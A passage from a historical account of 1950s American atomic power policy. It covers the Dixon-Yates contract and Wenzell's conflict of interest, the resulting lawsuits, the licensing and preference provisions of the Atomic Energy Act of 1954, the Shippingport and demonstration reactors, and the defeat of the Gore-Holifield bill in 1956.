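- The two parent groups' operating utilities would buy surplus power if the TVA took less than the agreed amount, and would make up shortages if the generators failed.
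- The AEC could cancel before the plant was finished if it no longer needed the power and the TVA did not want it.
- If the AEC canceled before the company had spent $40 million, it would cover the company's reasonable costs and debts and return the parent companies' investment.

The parent companies thus took on some of the risk of running the plant, and the government took on the risk that it would later decide it didn't need the plant.

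The Democrats had won control of Congress nine days before the signing, in elections where the contract was an issue. The new atomic law gave the Joint Committee thirty days of a congressional session to examine such a contract, unless the committee waived the waiting period. Congress was not in session, but on November 13 the outgoing committee voted 10 to 8 to waive it. The contract took effect on December 17. On January 28, 1955, the new committee withdrew the waiver, again by 10 to 8. One party could hold at most ten seats, so the members probably voted along party lines both times.

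### Adolphe Wenzell's two jobs

Adolphe Wenzell was a vice president and director of First Boston, a leading investment bank that arranged loans for utilities. In May 1953 the bank's chairman, George Woods, who approved of Eisenhower's power policy, offered Dodge its help. Dodge wanted someone to work out how much the government subsidized the TVA, and Woods lent him Wenzell. The Budget Bureau paid Wenzell only his travel costs and $10 a day for expenses, while the bank continued to pay his salary and bonus.

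Wenzell's report that September found a considerable subsidy. He also advised, though Dodge had not asked him to, that private or municipal plants should meet future demand in the TVA's territory. Dodge told him that the report was confidential, but Wenzell later showed it to Woods.

In January 1954 the Budget Bureau called Wenzell back to help with the Memphis plant. Rowland Hughes, Dodge's assistant director, wanted his advice on the interest rate the builders would have to pay. He also asked Wenzell to use his influence with utility executives to hurry them along. The cost of borrowing was the largest part of what the AEC would pay for the plant's capacity. On the $93 million of bonds that the companies later planned to sell, half a percentage point of interest would have come to $465,000 a year.

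Dixon asked Wenzell, as a personal favor, what rate First Boston thought such a project would have to pay. Wenzell got the figure from his colleagues at the bank, and both the companies' offers depended on it. He was the only government representative at the meeting where Dixon recruited Yates. He took part in the Budget Bureau's review of the first offer and then edited the companies' draft reply to the government's criticism of it, though they never sent the reply.

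The two courts differ on one piece of evidence, a letter to Dixon about the interest rate. The Supreme Court wrote that Wenzell signed it as an officer of First Boston, on the firm's stationery, but according to the Court of Claims it was a draft that nobody signed or delivered.

First Boston had a good chance of arranging the loans if the project went ahead, because it had financed a similar private plant for the AEC in Ohio. Wenzell shared in the bank's profits and received bonuses for business he brought in, so he could gain from a deal on which he was advising the government.

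Several people saw the conflict of interest early. Dixon's lawyer warned in February 1954 that advocates of public power would make the project look illegal if First Boston handled the financing. Wenzell raised the matter with Hughes, who thought he was exaggerating. On February 26 First Boston's lawyers told Wenzell to resign from the Budget Bureau at once and in writing. A colleague at the bureau told him he was "working both sides of the street."

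Wenzell never formally resigned as a consultant. He made his last trip to Washington in that role on April 3. On April 12, the day the companies submitted their second offer, he attended their meeting with First Boston as an officer of the bank. In May the companies agreed to give 60 percent of the financing fee to First Boston and 40 percent to another bank, Lehman Brothers.

Senator Lister Hill of Alabama, a Democrat, attacked Wenzell's conflict of interest in a speech on February 18, 1955. The next day Woods announced that First Boston would take no fee. The bank's executive committee had decided this the previous October but had not told the government. The Budget Bureau learned only on the day of Hill's speech that the companies had hired First Boston, although the AEC had known since July 1954.

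### Memphis builds its own plant

Senate committees kept investigating through the summer of 1955. Time reported in July that they had discovered that Sherman Adams, the White House chief of staff, had intervened. In June, when the House was about to vote on transmission lines for the plant, Adams had gotten the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the company's financing, to delay a hearing briefly. New testimony at the hearing could have affected the vote. The administration said Adams wanted legal advice before the hearing and the lawyers he needed were out of town.

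Memphis soon made the transmission lines unnecessary by deciding to build its own steam plant. *Dixon-Yates Contract* (The Press, 1955) reported that Mayor Frank Tobey assured Eisenhower in person that the city was serious, and that the president ordered the contract canceled on July 11. This outcome suited Eisenhower's stated preference for local over federal solutions. Memphis would still have public power, but the city would build the plant instead of the TVA or a private utility.

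Kefauver claimed that Eisenhower had to cancel the contract because the scandal around it kept growing. Both courts accepted the simpler explanation that the government no longer needed the electricity. Still, the investigations gave the White House a good reason to welcome the city's offer.

### The administration's defense

The administration had a reasonable case on the policy. Eisenhower had announced in his first State of the Union message that he wanted private companies or local communities to provide power plants, and Congress had declined to pay for Fulton in 1952. The administration was also entitled, as the U.S. Court of Claims put it, to hire an adviser who agreed with its aims.

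Officials rejected the companies' first offer as too expensive, and Wenzell himself told the Budget Bureau that the offer's cost estimates were too high. A different team negotiated the final contract over four months. In court the government conceded that the contract was honest and the result of hard bargaining.

There is also no evidence that Wenzell distorted the interest rate. One of Dixon's representatives asked other banks and investors what rate such a project would have to pay, and they also said about 3½ percent. Wenzell's superiors knew where he worked, and First Boston took no fee in the end. Time, which sympathized with the administration, admitted there had been mistakes but did not think they amounted to a scandal.

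These points answer the charge of corruption better than the charge of bad judgment. While he was still advising the government, Wenzell expected his bank to get the business, and the bank gave up its fee only later. A fair interest rate also does not explain why the AEC was buying electricity for Memphis, or why the government had recommended one group before hearing from any other.

### The companies' suit

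In November 1955 the AEC told the companies that, on its lawyers' advice, it did not recognize the contract as an obligation. They sued for the money they had spent, but not for lost profits. The government's lawyers then argued that Wenzell's conflict of interest had made the contract unenforceable.

They also adopted some arguments that the administration had once opposed. One of the Democrats' objections, according to Time, was that the AEC had no legal authority to make the contract, and the government now argued the same in court. It also argued that the Joint Committee could not have waived the thirty-day wait while Congress was out of session, although the AEC and the Justice Department had argued the opposite in 1955.

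The Court of Claims ruled for the companies on July 15, 1959, by three judges to two, and awarded them $1,867,545.56. It found that Congress had written the relevant section of the 1954 law to authorize this kind of contract. Judge Madden's opinion compared Wenzell to a steel company's engineer who advises the government on whether it can build a bridge. The contractor who gets the job later buys steel from the engineer's company. If this made the contract void, Madden thought, the government could hardly consult anyone from industry. He found "something essentially cynical" in the government's defense, because its own officials had kept Wenzell at work after the companies warned about him.

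Stanley Reed, a retired Supreme Court justice sitting with the Court of Claims, dissented in *Mississippi Valley Generating Co. v. United States*. He accepted that Wenzell had no improper motive. But Congress had made it a crime to negotiate for the government with a conflict of interest, and Reed reasoned that no court should enforce a contract that resulted from such negotiations. Open Casebook's *History of Government Ethics* describes his dissent as the basis for the Supreme Court's later decision.

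The Supreme Court reversed the award on January 9, 1961, by six to three. Chief Justice Earl Warren based his opinion on a criminal statute that dated from 1863, when Congress was reacting to corruption in the purchase of Civil War supplies. The statute barred anyone with a direct or indirect interest in a business's profits or contracts from acting for the government in dealings with that business.

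Warren held that the conflict-of-interest law forbids a government agent to conduct business for the government if he may benefit financially from the outcome. The law applies even if the agent was not corrupt and the government lost no money, because its purpose is to keep officials away from temptation. The knowledge and approval of Wenzell's superiors did not exempt him. The contract was unenforceable, and since the government had received nothing under it, the companies recovered nothing.

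The opinion expressly left open whether public or private power was better policy and whether the contract's terms were reasonable, so it is not evidence that a private plant was a bad idea or that the price was too high.

Justice John Harlan, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that Wenzell had acted as the government's agent. But he thought an indirect interest required an existing understanding, even a tacit one, between First Boston and the companies, and the Court of Claims had found none. Without such a test, a part-time adviser would have to guess whether his employer's chances of future business were good enough to make his work a crime. This objection is serious, but Wenzell's own case was clearer because he and several lawyers had seen the danger at the time.

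### Trust between the AEC and congressional Democrats

The affair gave Democrats reasons to distrust Strauss in particular. Around the start of 1955, Time covered the SEC's hearings on the company's financing. Thomas Allen, the president of Memphis's city utility, told the SEC that West Memphis was the worst place for a plant to serve the city. The site might flood, and the power would need a $10 million line across the river.

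Strauss replied at a press conference that the Army Corps of Engineers had surveyed sixteen sites and approved West Memphis. The Army's acting chief of engineers denied that the corps had inspected the sites or had anything to do with the choice. Strauss then blamed "a slip of the tongue" and admitted that only engineers working for the companies had recommended the site. He also told reporters that he regretted that the TVA had not negotiated the contract directly, and that he did not know why it had not. A year earlier, in talks that began in Strauss's office, Dixon had proposed that the TVA sign the contract.

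What the AEC knew about Wenzell is harder to settle. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on a finding that nobody at the AEC was known to have learned before December 1954 that he was meeting with the companies and giving them information. But according to the same record, Nichols asked Wenzell in April 1954 to encourage the companies to refine their figures. Nichols must at least have known that Wenzell was in touch with the companies, even if he knew nothing about the advice on interest rates.

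The AEC had at first raised much the same objections to the contract as the Democrats, but it signed anyway and defended the contract for months. Democrats could conclude that the commissioners' judgment counted for little once the White House had decided a question of public power. Anderson, one of the contract's leading opponents, became chairman of the Joint Committee in January 1955. Under the new atomic law, the AEC would decide which private reactors to license and which to help. Anderson and his allies now had a reason to write more of those decisions into law instead of leaving them to Strauss.

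## The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the first reactors built under it

In July 1954, before either house debated the bill at length, the Joint Committee agreed unanimously that private companies should be able to own reactors and use nuclear fuel, according to Marks. Even Holifield and Price, who had wanted to wait, agreed. After that, an entirely public reactor industry was unlikely. On the floor, members fought over what public bodies and federal agencies would get alongside the companies, and over the AEC's plan to buy electricity for Memphis.

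### The Senate filibuster

TIME's *Mushrooming Words* traces the filibuster to a rider by Anderson that would have stopped that purchase. Senators spoke for six days before the majority leader, William Knowland of California, publicly treated the speeches as a filibuster.

By July 21 the senators had two competing texts. Homer Ferguson, a Michigan Republican, wanted to let the AEC buy private power for delivery to the TVA, to replace power the AEC took from the TVA elsewhere. Anderson's substitute would have limited the AEC to suppliers who delivered directly to its own plants. Sam Ervin, a North Carolina Democrat, had persuaded Ferguson to add the thirty-day review that the Joint Committee later waived for Dixon-Yates. The committee could not veto a contract, but Ferguson said Congress would have time to withdraw the AEC's authority if it disliked one.

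The debate that evening, which the Congressional Record (1954) prints in full, was largely about who should make federal power policy. John Stennis, a Mississippi Democrat who opposed any expansion of the TVA's territory, read testimony by Nichols, the AEC's general manager. Nichols had told the Joint Committee that when the AEC forwarded the companies' proposal to the Budget Bureau, it made clear that it did not agree on the wisdom of such a contract. Stennis thought it a shame to drag the agency responsible for atomic weapons into a quarrel about electricity. John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, argued that Congress should make any changes to the TVA in a separate bill, after hearings on that question. Hickenlooper replied that the Joint Committee had held hearings on replacement power and that the Senate had spent days discussing almost nothing else.

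Ferguson's best argument came from the TVA's history. When the TVA wanted a steam plant at Johnsonville, Tennessee, its supporters said they did not have to prove that the plant's electricity would reach defense factories, because power put into a system at one point benefits the whole system. By the same reasoning, a plant across the river from Memphis could replace power that the AEC used at Paducah. The engineering argument was sound, but it did not address Cooper's complaint that the Senate was changing the TVA through a bill about something else.

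The Senate rejected Anderson's substitute by 55 votes to 36, as Voteview's *83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 189* records, and allowed the AEC to make such contracts. A day later, in the public side's largest victory of the debate, it voted 45 to 41 for an amendment by Edwin Johnson, a Colorado Democrat on the Joint Committee, that would have let the federal government produce atomic power commercially. The Charlotte News reported that opponents of the original bill saw the amendment as a blow against private monopoly, and that Anderson thought it would nullify the previous day's decision.

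Of the 96 senators, 91 voted on Anderson's substitute, 36 of them in favor. Even if those 36 and all five absentees had voted for Johnson's amendment, it would have had only 41 votes, four fewer than it received. At least four senators must therefore have voted against Anderson on Wednesday and for Johnson on Thursday. Those votes were compatible, because a senator could be willing to let the AEC buy from a private company and also want the government to be able to build reactors for itself.

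By then the Senate was sitting around the clock, according to *Long Senate Session*, a July 22 wire story in Papers Past. Knowland moved to limit debate, but few Republicans expected him to get the 64 votes he needed. The Senate passed its version of the bill on July 27.

The House does not allow filibusters, and its leaders had planned four hours of general debate plus a short time for each amendment. TIME's *Housework* reports that the argument over public and private power ran so much longer than the Speaker had expected that the session lasted until 3:14 the next morning, making it the longest in years.

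A conference committee, which reconciles the two houses' bills, then removed the Johnson amendment. On August 13 the Senate rejected the committee's report by 48 votes to 41, a roll call that Voteview's *83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 242* lists as a key vote. The negotiators met again, and on August 16 Sterling Cole, the New York Republican who chaired the Joint Committee, submitted a second report, the House of Representatives' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954). It also left out the Johnson amendment, but Congress passed the bill. On August 24 Roger Jones of the Budget Bureau recommended in *Budget Bureau Reviews the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) that Eisenhower approve the bill, and the president signed it on August 30.

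### Licenses for public and private owners

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (U.S. Congress, 1954) required anyone who wanted to own a reactor to get a license from the AEC. Both public and private applicants were eligible, because the act's definition of a "person" who could apply included companies, states, cities and every federal agency except the AEC itself. The TVA could therefore apply, just as a private utility could.

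There were two main kinds of license for power reactors:

- A commercial license could last up to forty years and was renewable. The AEC could issue one only after finding in writing that the type of reactor was developed enough to be "of practical value" to industry or commerce.
- A research license was for reactors that would help to demonstrate that value. The AEC was to regulate these as lightly as safety and national security allowed.

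A licensed company owned its reactor but not the fuel. The government kept title to all enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, including any plutonium that a private reactor made. It charged for the use of fuel and paid the reactor's owner a "fair price" for producing new material. The AEC could guarantee that price for up to seven years and had to consider the material's value for the government's intended use when setting it, so companies could still hope for the income from military plutonium that most of the early study groups had counted on. The AEC also had some discretion to help reactor owners through the price, but it had to pay all licensed producers the same price for the same material.

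The government also kept emergency powers over the plants. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the AEC could suspend licenses, take back the fuel, or order a reactor to operate, as long as it paid compensation for the damage. A utility's ownership of a reactor was therefore more limited than its ownership of a coal plant.

Congress also tried to protect competition. Licenses could not be exclusive, and the AEC usually had to ask the attorney general whether a commercial license would conflict with the antitrust laws before issuing it. The attorney general had ninety days to reply, and the government had to publish the advice. But the AEC did not have to seek this advice for a research license, the only kind that anyone needed in the 1950s. Officials therefore had no duty to review the market power of the first companies to build large reactors, even though public-power advocates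 feared their head start.

Marks mentions a much harsher judgment by a Professor Adams, who wrote in the Columbia Law Review that the Act "throttles competition and restricts opportunity." His claim is hard to reconcile with nonexclusive licenses that a city could obtain as easily as a company. Adams's concern about concentration was more reasonable for the experimental years, when no antitrust review was required and only a few firms knew the technology.

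Marks saw the licensing clauses as the private side's real victory. They ended the government's monopoly without giving private companies one, and the public-power movement thereby lost its best chance to grow as it had through federal dams. The provisions favoring public power should be weighed against that loss.

### Preference in commercial licenses

When the AEC granted commercial licenses, it had to give preference to public agencies and cooperatives, and to areas where electricity was expensive. Congress had given public applicants a similar advantage in licenses for dams.

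Marks doubted that the preference would matter much, since reactors, unlike good dam sites, were not scarce. It might help a public system trying to take over a private utility's territory, but even then the utility could probably get fuel for its own plant. The two would be competing for customers, and a license could not decide the outcome.

A simpler obstacle was that the preference for public bodies did not apply to research licenses, so the AEC treated all applicants for them alike. By 1955 private groups were planning reactors of 100,000 to 200,000 kilowatts, as large as modern coal plants. These all qualified as research projects because nobody could yet show that such a reactor would pay. Marks thought there was an argument for favoring public bodies for research licenses too, but he conceded that Congress had probably intended the AEC's reading.

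The preference for public applicants would therefore begin only when the AEC declared a type of reactor commercially practical. Until then, private companies could build full-size plants without public applicants taking priority over them.

The clause did give public agencies a useful political argument. They could say that if Congress wanted them to have first claim on commercial reactors, the government should help them take part in the experiments that had to come first. Marks thought the argument was already influencing the AEC by the fall of 1955, when it began offering the kind of help public systems needed.

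### The dispute over power from West Milton

Another clause let the AEC sell electricity from its own experimental reactors, or electricity that its production reactors generated while making material for weapons. It had to give preference to public bodies and cooperatives, or to private utilities in high-cost areas that no public body or cooperative served.

In 1955 there was little such power to buy. The AEC's production reactors made no electricity. The wartime ones at Hanford gave off enough heat to warm the Columbia River measurably, but *A Demonstration At Shippingport*, an article in American Heritage, explains that the heat was at too low a temperature to generate power efficiently. Congress had also limited what the AEC could offer from experimental reactors. A reactor that produced cheap and reliable electricity was a commercial plant, which the AEC could not build, so electricity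 from the reactors it could build would probably be expensive or unreliable.

The small reactor at West Milton, New York, was the first test of the clause. On July 13, 1955, the AEC announced a price of 3 mills per kilowatt-hour for its electricity, far below cost. Private and public utilities both wanted to buy the electricity, and the public agencies claimed their preference. Senator Hubert Humphrey and Representative Joe Evins, both Democrats, raised the dispute in Congress in early August. On September 9, Representative Irwin Davidson of New York accused the AEC of giving a private utility the "inside track." Alex Radin, the general manager of the American Public Power Association, took up the issue the same day in a speech to the state's municipal utilities.

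Very little money was at stake. The reactor produced an insignificant amount of electricity, and a utility could not count on it to serve ordinary customers. Marks pointed out that a kilowatt-hour from a reactor is physically the same as any other, so he assumed the buyers wanted the prestige of selling atomic power.

The public agencies also wanted a precedent on delivery, because the 1954 clause gave public bodies preference in buying electricity but did not cover how it would reach them. A city could not use its right to buy power from West Milton unless someone carried the power there. The agencies argued that the AEC had a duty to arrange for private lines to carry it, a practice called wheeling, as the government had done for power from federal dams. Otherwise, the private utility that owned the nearest lines would usually be the only practical buyer, whatever its place in the order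 of preference.

Low prices could have made the preference much more valuable. The 1954 Act allowed the AEC to sell power further below cost than older federal power laws did, requiring only that its prices be "reasonable and nondiscriminatory," subject to regulation by the appropriate agency. Marks thought that a future AEC with different politics might build large experimental reactors and sell their power cheaply enough to attract ordinary utilities. Public bodies would then have first claim on that cheap power. The value of the preference depended on what the AEC chose to build and charge, and under Strauss it was unlikely to use either decision to expand public power.

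### The ban on commercial federal plants

The private side won its most explicit victory in a sentence at the end of the same section, which denied the AEC authority to sell energy for commercial use unless it came from the agency's research facilities or production reactors. The AEC could build a reactor to test a design or make plutonium and sell the electricity, but it could not build one simply to supply customers.

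The Johnson amendment would instead have authorized the AEC to build commercial plants or to have other federal agencies do so. The Department of the Interior would have sold the electricity under the Flood Control Act of 1944, with preference for public agencies and cooperatives. An administration that shared Roosevelt's aims could have tried to expand public power with reactors, as the government had done with dams.

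Marks nevertheless thought that losing the Johnson amendment might not matter much, because a later Congress could change the ban by passing another law. If the political mood favored federal reactors when commercial plants became feasible, the agencies could get new authority and money together. Otherwise the amendment would not have helped them, because Congress would still have had to appropriate the money and, in most cases, pass a further act authorizing the plant.

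The TVA's experience supports him, because it shows that a federal power agency could do little with authority to build unless it also had an appropriation. The TVA already had general authority to generate and sell electricity, but it could not build the Fulton steam plant because Congress would not pay for it. It also could not spend its power revenues on new generating projects without congressional approval, under a provision of the Government Corporations Appropriation Act of 1948 that Fulbright put into the Record of July 21.

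Still, the amendment might have helped public power in a way that Marks did not discuss. Interior's power agencies already sold electricity wholesale to public systems, and some ran transmission lines. The public agencies at West Milton lacked that kind of help. If Interior had been responsible for marketing, a city that wanted power from a federal reactor would have dealt with an agency experienced in delivering it, instead of asking the AEC to take on an unfamiliar job.

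Congress adopted a partial substitute for the Johnson amendment, but Marks doubted that it would let federal agencies skip any of the usual legislative steps. Congress also kept modest oversight of private sellers by making interstate sales of nuclear electricity subject to the Federal Power Commission's usual regulation. On July 21 Senator Warren Magnuson, a Washington Democrat, had complained that he could not tell what role the commission would have under the bill. He recalled that the commission had ordered utilities to remove more than $1.6 billion of inflated value from their accounts, and he feared the same abuse in atomic power. The final law met part of his objection, but several large utilities, including Detroit Edison and Commonwealth Edison, avoided the commission's jurisdiction by staying out of interstate commerce.

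### Who owned Shippingport

The AEC began the first large American power reactor, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, under the 1946 Act, so the project did not depend on the new law. It was a government reactor with a private partner.

The design came from the Navy. In April 1952 the AEC authorized Westinghouse to start work on a large reactor for aircraft carriers. Pressurized water would cool the reactor and slow its neutrons, as in the submarine reactors already being built by Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear program. Eisenhower's budget officials cut the carrier project early in 1953. The AEC and the Joint Committee then got permission from Congress to spend up to $7 million of existing funds on a version for use on land. On October 22 the AEC announced that it would build and own a 60,000-kilowatt demonstration plant under Rickover's direction.

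Some members of the Joint Committee had doubts about turning a naval project into a civilian one, and about building at full scale when the plant had no chance of producing electricity at a competitive cost. An offer from the Duquesne Light Company, a private utility in Pittsburgh, removed most of these doubts. As Holl and colleagues describe the terms, the company would:

- provide the site, on the Ohio River, and the turbine and generator plant at no cost to the government
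- operate and maintain the whole facility
- contribute to the cost of developing and building the reactor, which the government would own
- buy the AEC's output at rates favorable to the government

The AEC told the Joint Committee that the offer was almost too good to believe. Philip Fleger, Duquesne's chairman at the time, later told American Heritage that controlling pollution was the basic reason for the bid. Pittsburgh had introduced strict smoke controls and was considering limits on sulfur, and residents were resisting a coal plant that the company wanted to build on the Allegheny River. A utility could therefore want a reactor before reactors were competitive, at least if the government paid for most of the risky part.

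Eisenhower started construction at Shippingport on September 6, 1954, a week after he signed the Act. He passed a wand over a neutron counter, and the signal set a bulldozer moving at the site, 1,200 miles away.

The plant also shows that the new preference clause had little effect at first. Shippingport was the only large experimental power reactor the AEC was building in 1955, so its electricity was the largest supply the preference might have covered. But the AEC had made its arrangements with Duquesne before the clause became law, so public bodies had no claim on the reactor's output even though taxpayers owned it.

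### The demonstration program

Soon after the November 1954 elections, the AEC announced its Power Demonstration Reactor Program, which reversed the Shippingport terms. A company or public agency would take overall responsibility for the project and would design, build, own and run the reactor. The AEC would lend the fuel, charging only for what the reactor burned, and open its laboratories for research. It would also help pay for development, for making parts, and for experimental operation. The Act allowed this aid by authorizing the AEC to support research, including demonstrations of a reactor's practical value.

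Four groups replied to the first invitation, each with a different reactor:

- A group led by Commonwealth Edison proposed a boiling-water reactor at Dresden, near Chicago.
- A group led by Detroit Edison proposed a breeder, later named the Enrico Fermi plant.
- Yankee Atomic Electric proposed a pressurized-water reactor in western Massachusetts.
- The Consumers Public Power District of Columbus, Nebraska, proposed a reactor with sodium cooling and a graphite moderator.

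None of the applicants strictly followed the AEC's criteria, and two proposed to take part in what were really government projects. In August 1955 the AEC approved the Chicago and Detroit proposals, whose sponsors, according to Marks, asked for no substantial government help except insurance. It provisionally turned down Yankee and the Nebraska district because both wanted considerable aid.

The AEC treated private and public applicants alike, and Marks saw no arbitrary discrimination. But this put the Nebraska district at a disadvantage because, like most public systems, it lacked a private utility's means of paying for research.

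The second round, which the AEC announced on September 21, 1955, suited public systems better. It called for small reactors of 5,000 to 40,000 kilowatts, which interested public systems more than private utilities, and it offered the prospect of substantial financial help, which public systems needed more. The AEC was willing to consider building and owning the reactor while a utility or other organization owned the turbine and generator. The official purpose was to improve small reactors, which had fallen behind large ones. The National Security Council also wanted more work on them because they might sell better abroad. On October 27 the AEC agreed to reconsider the Nebraska proposal on terms that would include considerable assistance, and it later accepted that project and Yankee's.

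| Project | Owner of the reactor | Owner of the turbine and generator | Owner of the fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shippingport | AEC | Duquesne Light | Federal government |
| Demonstration program, first invitation | Company or public agency | Company or public agency | Federal government |
| Demonstration program, second invitation | AEC, as one option | Power agency or company | Federal government |

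The Act's research provisions were more useful to public systems than its preference clauses. They allowed the AEC to pay for a reactor that a small public utility could not afford, without deciding whether that utility had priority over a private one. This helped existing public systems gain experience, but it did not help them take customers from private companies the way cheap power from federal dams had.

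The arrangement created what Holl and colleagues call the "Shippingport dilemma" for the AEC. The AEC doubted that private industry had the resources to take the necessary risks, or would make the right decisions about the technology. But the more the AEC helped, the more each project resembled Shippingport, a government reactor with a private partner, and the program was meant to move reactors out of government hands. If it helped less, it had less say over which reactors were built and how quickly.

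The AEC was satisfied with the results of the first round, but Congress was not much impressed. Eisenhower hoped for something more dramatic, such as a nuclear-powered ship that would advertise peaceful uses of atomic energy.

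## The Gore-Holifield bill of 1956 and the Hanford dispute that followed

Democrats on the Joint Committee thought the AEC's civilian program lacked money and direction. By the second round the demonstration program had seven projects, but in mid-1956 the country still had no large power reactor in operation. Each project needed a sponsor who liked the design and would pay part of the cost. Gore and Holifield wanted Congress to order the AEC to build large reactors itself.

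Anderson had hoped for a federal program of this kind since early 1955, when the Joint Committee set up a panel under Robert McKinney to study the peaceful uses of atomic energy. In *Atoms for Peace and War*, the AEC's official history, Richard Hewlett and Jack Holl write that he wanted such a program to be a key plank in the Democrats' 1956 platform. Atomic Insights' *Senator Clinton Anderson on fossil fuel opposition to atomic energy* quotes both their account of the bill's defeat and Anderson's, from his memoir *Outsider in the Senate*.

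### Six federal reactors

Gore's first version, S. 2725, dated from 1955. Holifield sponsored a companion bill in the House, H.R. 10805. The Joint Committee published its hearings on the two bills as *Accelerating civilian reactor program* (1956). The bill directed the AEC to build six large nuclear power projects in different regions. The federal government would pay for the reactors and own them. Atomic Insights puts the cost at $440 million.

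That comes to about $73 million per project. At $500 per kilowatt, the figure in the earlier example, this would buy a reactor of almost 150,000 kilowatts, about the size that private groups were planning. The six reactors together would have produced about 880,000 kilowatts. By comparison, the Dixon-Yates plant alone was to supply 600,000 kilowatts, and the AEC's plant at Paducah used about a million. The six reactors could not have taken much of the national market from private utilities.

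The plan to spread the six federal reactors across the country mattered more. Like Roosevelt's four river projects, they could have served as yardsticks, because a state commission could have studied the construction and operating costs of a public plant nearby. Utilities that remembered what followed the river projects had reason to worry about what a first set of reactors might lead to.

If the AEC had sold the six reactors' output under the 1954 Act's preference clause, public systems in several regions would have had first claim on a new supply of federal power.

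Anderson wrote that he spent a great deal of time softening parts of the bill, hoping to avoid an open fight between public and private power. The committee put the modified version into two new bills. It sent the Senate its report on S. 4146, *Civilian atomic power acceleration program* (1956), on June 29, and the House its report on H.R. 12061, *Providing for civilian atomic power acceleration program* (1956), on July 5. *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* (Touran, 2019), a reader's summary of the official history, describes the plan the House debated as one for reactors that would supply power to the AEC's own sites, where they would be built.

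This was a real concession, because if the AEC used all the electricity itself, it would have none to sell to towns and no reason to apply the preference clause. The government would be making power for its own weapons plants, which even many opponents of the TVA might accept.

But the private side still had reason to oppose the softened bill. The Dixon-Yates dispute had shown that supplying the AEC with power could free up power for other customers. A federal reactor at Paducah would have reduced the AEC's need for TVA power, so the TVA could have sent more to Memphis. The reactor would then have served the same purpose as the rejected Fulton steam plant. Elsewhere, a reactor on an AEC site might have taken business from the private utilities that supplied the AEC under long-term contracts.

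### Gore's case for speed

Gore had spoken of uranium as public property in the 1954 debate, but his main argument in 1956 was about the Cold War. Holl and colleagues report that he said it would be "catastrophic" to lose the race for nuclear power to the Soviet Union. He also spoke of a "clear moral responsibility" to develop it, which would counter Soviet propaganda that Americans were warmongers. Touran read the official history as showing that Gore cared more about competing with the Soviets than about public power.

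The administration could not easily dismiss this argument, because Eisenhower had made a similar one. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, he had proposed an international pool of nuclear material for peaceful uses. He believed other nations would eventually acquire their own nuclear knowledge, and he wanted to use the American lead while it lasted. One official described the hoped-for result to Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant to the president, as an "Atomic Marshall Plan" for the world.

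The Soviet government had been running a small nuclear power plant since 1954, and the British government was finishing Calder Hall, a much larger station that opened in October 1956. These rival programs were weak evidence that the United States was in danger. Britain needed a new fuel more than the United States did, and Calder Hall also made plutonium. In most of the United States, coal was so cheap that a delay in nuclear power would have cost electricity customers nothing. The country stood to lose prestige, export sales and some influence over the countries that would buy reactors. "Catastrophic" was too strong a word for these losses, but they were good reasons for a larger program.

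Gore's position was stronger on the choice between government and industry, because the AEC shared some of his doubts about private companies. The administration said that competitive nuclear power was a goal of national importance. If companies might not reach that goal, the administration needed a better reason for letting them set the pace than a general preference for private enterprise.

There was also a technical case against the bill, because engineers did not yet know which design would be cheapest. Ordering six large plants would have committed $440 million before the smaller experiments produced results. If two of the six designs had proved poor, the government would have spent almost $150 million on plants that nobody wanted to copy. A slower program could have tested the designs on a small scale first and spent the large sums on the best ones.

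Supporters of the bill could answer that the AEC was already building a full-size plant at Shippingport, with no prospect of competitive electricity, because it expected to learn things there that it could not learn from a small experiment. They could also say that building several designs at once would show sooner which was best. Both sides were guessing how much builders would learn from a large reactor, and the administration accepted that risk for one plant but not for six more.

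### Strauss, the utilities and the coal industry

Strauss suspected the Democrats of wanting an "atomic TVA," and Holl and colleagues call him the bill's intractable foe. The AEC itself planned to persuade companies to finance, build and operate plants using each of the promising designs. Its first invitation alone had drawn sponsors for four designs. On this view, six federal plants would largely repeat what others were willing to do for less public money. But these were still only proposals, and the AEC had at first turned down two of the four because their sponsors wanted too much help.

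Private industry joined the AEC and the White House in opposing the bill. Anderson also blamed the coal industry, which, he wrote, saw any form of atomic generation as a threat. The utilities objected to government ownership because they wanted reactors for themselves, but coal companies stood to lose as much business to a private reactor as to a federal one. The two industries could therefore agree to defeat the bill without agreeing on who should build reactors.

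Six reactors would have done the mines little direct harm. Producing 880,000 kilowatts 80 percent of the time, they would have generated about 6 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A coal plant of the period, which turned about a third of its heat into electricity, would have burned roughly two and a half million tons of coal to generate that much. American mines produced about 500 million tons a year, so the loss would have been half of 1 percent of output, even if every kilowatt-hour had replaced coal. The industry had more to fear from what the government might build next, and from competing with a fuel that taxpayers had paid to develop.

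Anderson's account of the coal interests is credible but one-sided. He had sponsored the losing bill, and he tended to blame fuel companies for his defeats. In the same memoir, he recalls that two of the men who stood in the way of his atomic rocket project had ties to oil companies, which made him think petroleum interests were trying to strangle it. He then concedes that the rocket's main problem was its lack of any apparent military use.

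Anderson later formed a similar theory about Strauss. According to Hewlett and Holl, he convinced himself that the AEC chairman opposed nuclear power altogether because it threatened the Rockefeller family's holdings in fossil fuels. Strauss had been a financial adviser to the Rockefellers from 1950 to 1953, according to Atomic Insights. But he had spent three years promoting private reactors, and his dislike of federal power is enough to explain why he fought this bill.

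### The Senate and House votes

The Senate passed S. 4146 in July. Holl and colleagues say it passed easily, while Anderson remembered a margin of nine votes, which was comfortable but not overwhelming in a chamber of 96. In 1954 the Senate had voted by a margin of only four to adopt the Johnson amendment, which would have allowed commercial federal reactors.

The House took up its bill on July 24 and debated it for seven hours. Democratic leaders struggled to hold their members together, and Sterling Cole, the Joint Committee's former chairman, won several amendments that the administration favored. The House then voted to send the bill back to committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Calendar 84th Congress* lists that vote as the last action on H.R. 12061. Congress adjourned three days later, so the committee had no time to try again.

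The bill lost by twelve votes on a motion to recommit. Hewlett and Holl count 27 Democrats who did not vote and another 27 who sided with the Republicans. A tie would have defeated the motion, so the bill would have survived if six of the Democrats who sided with the Republicans had switched, although it would still have included Cole's changes.

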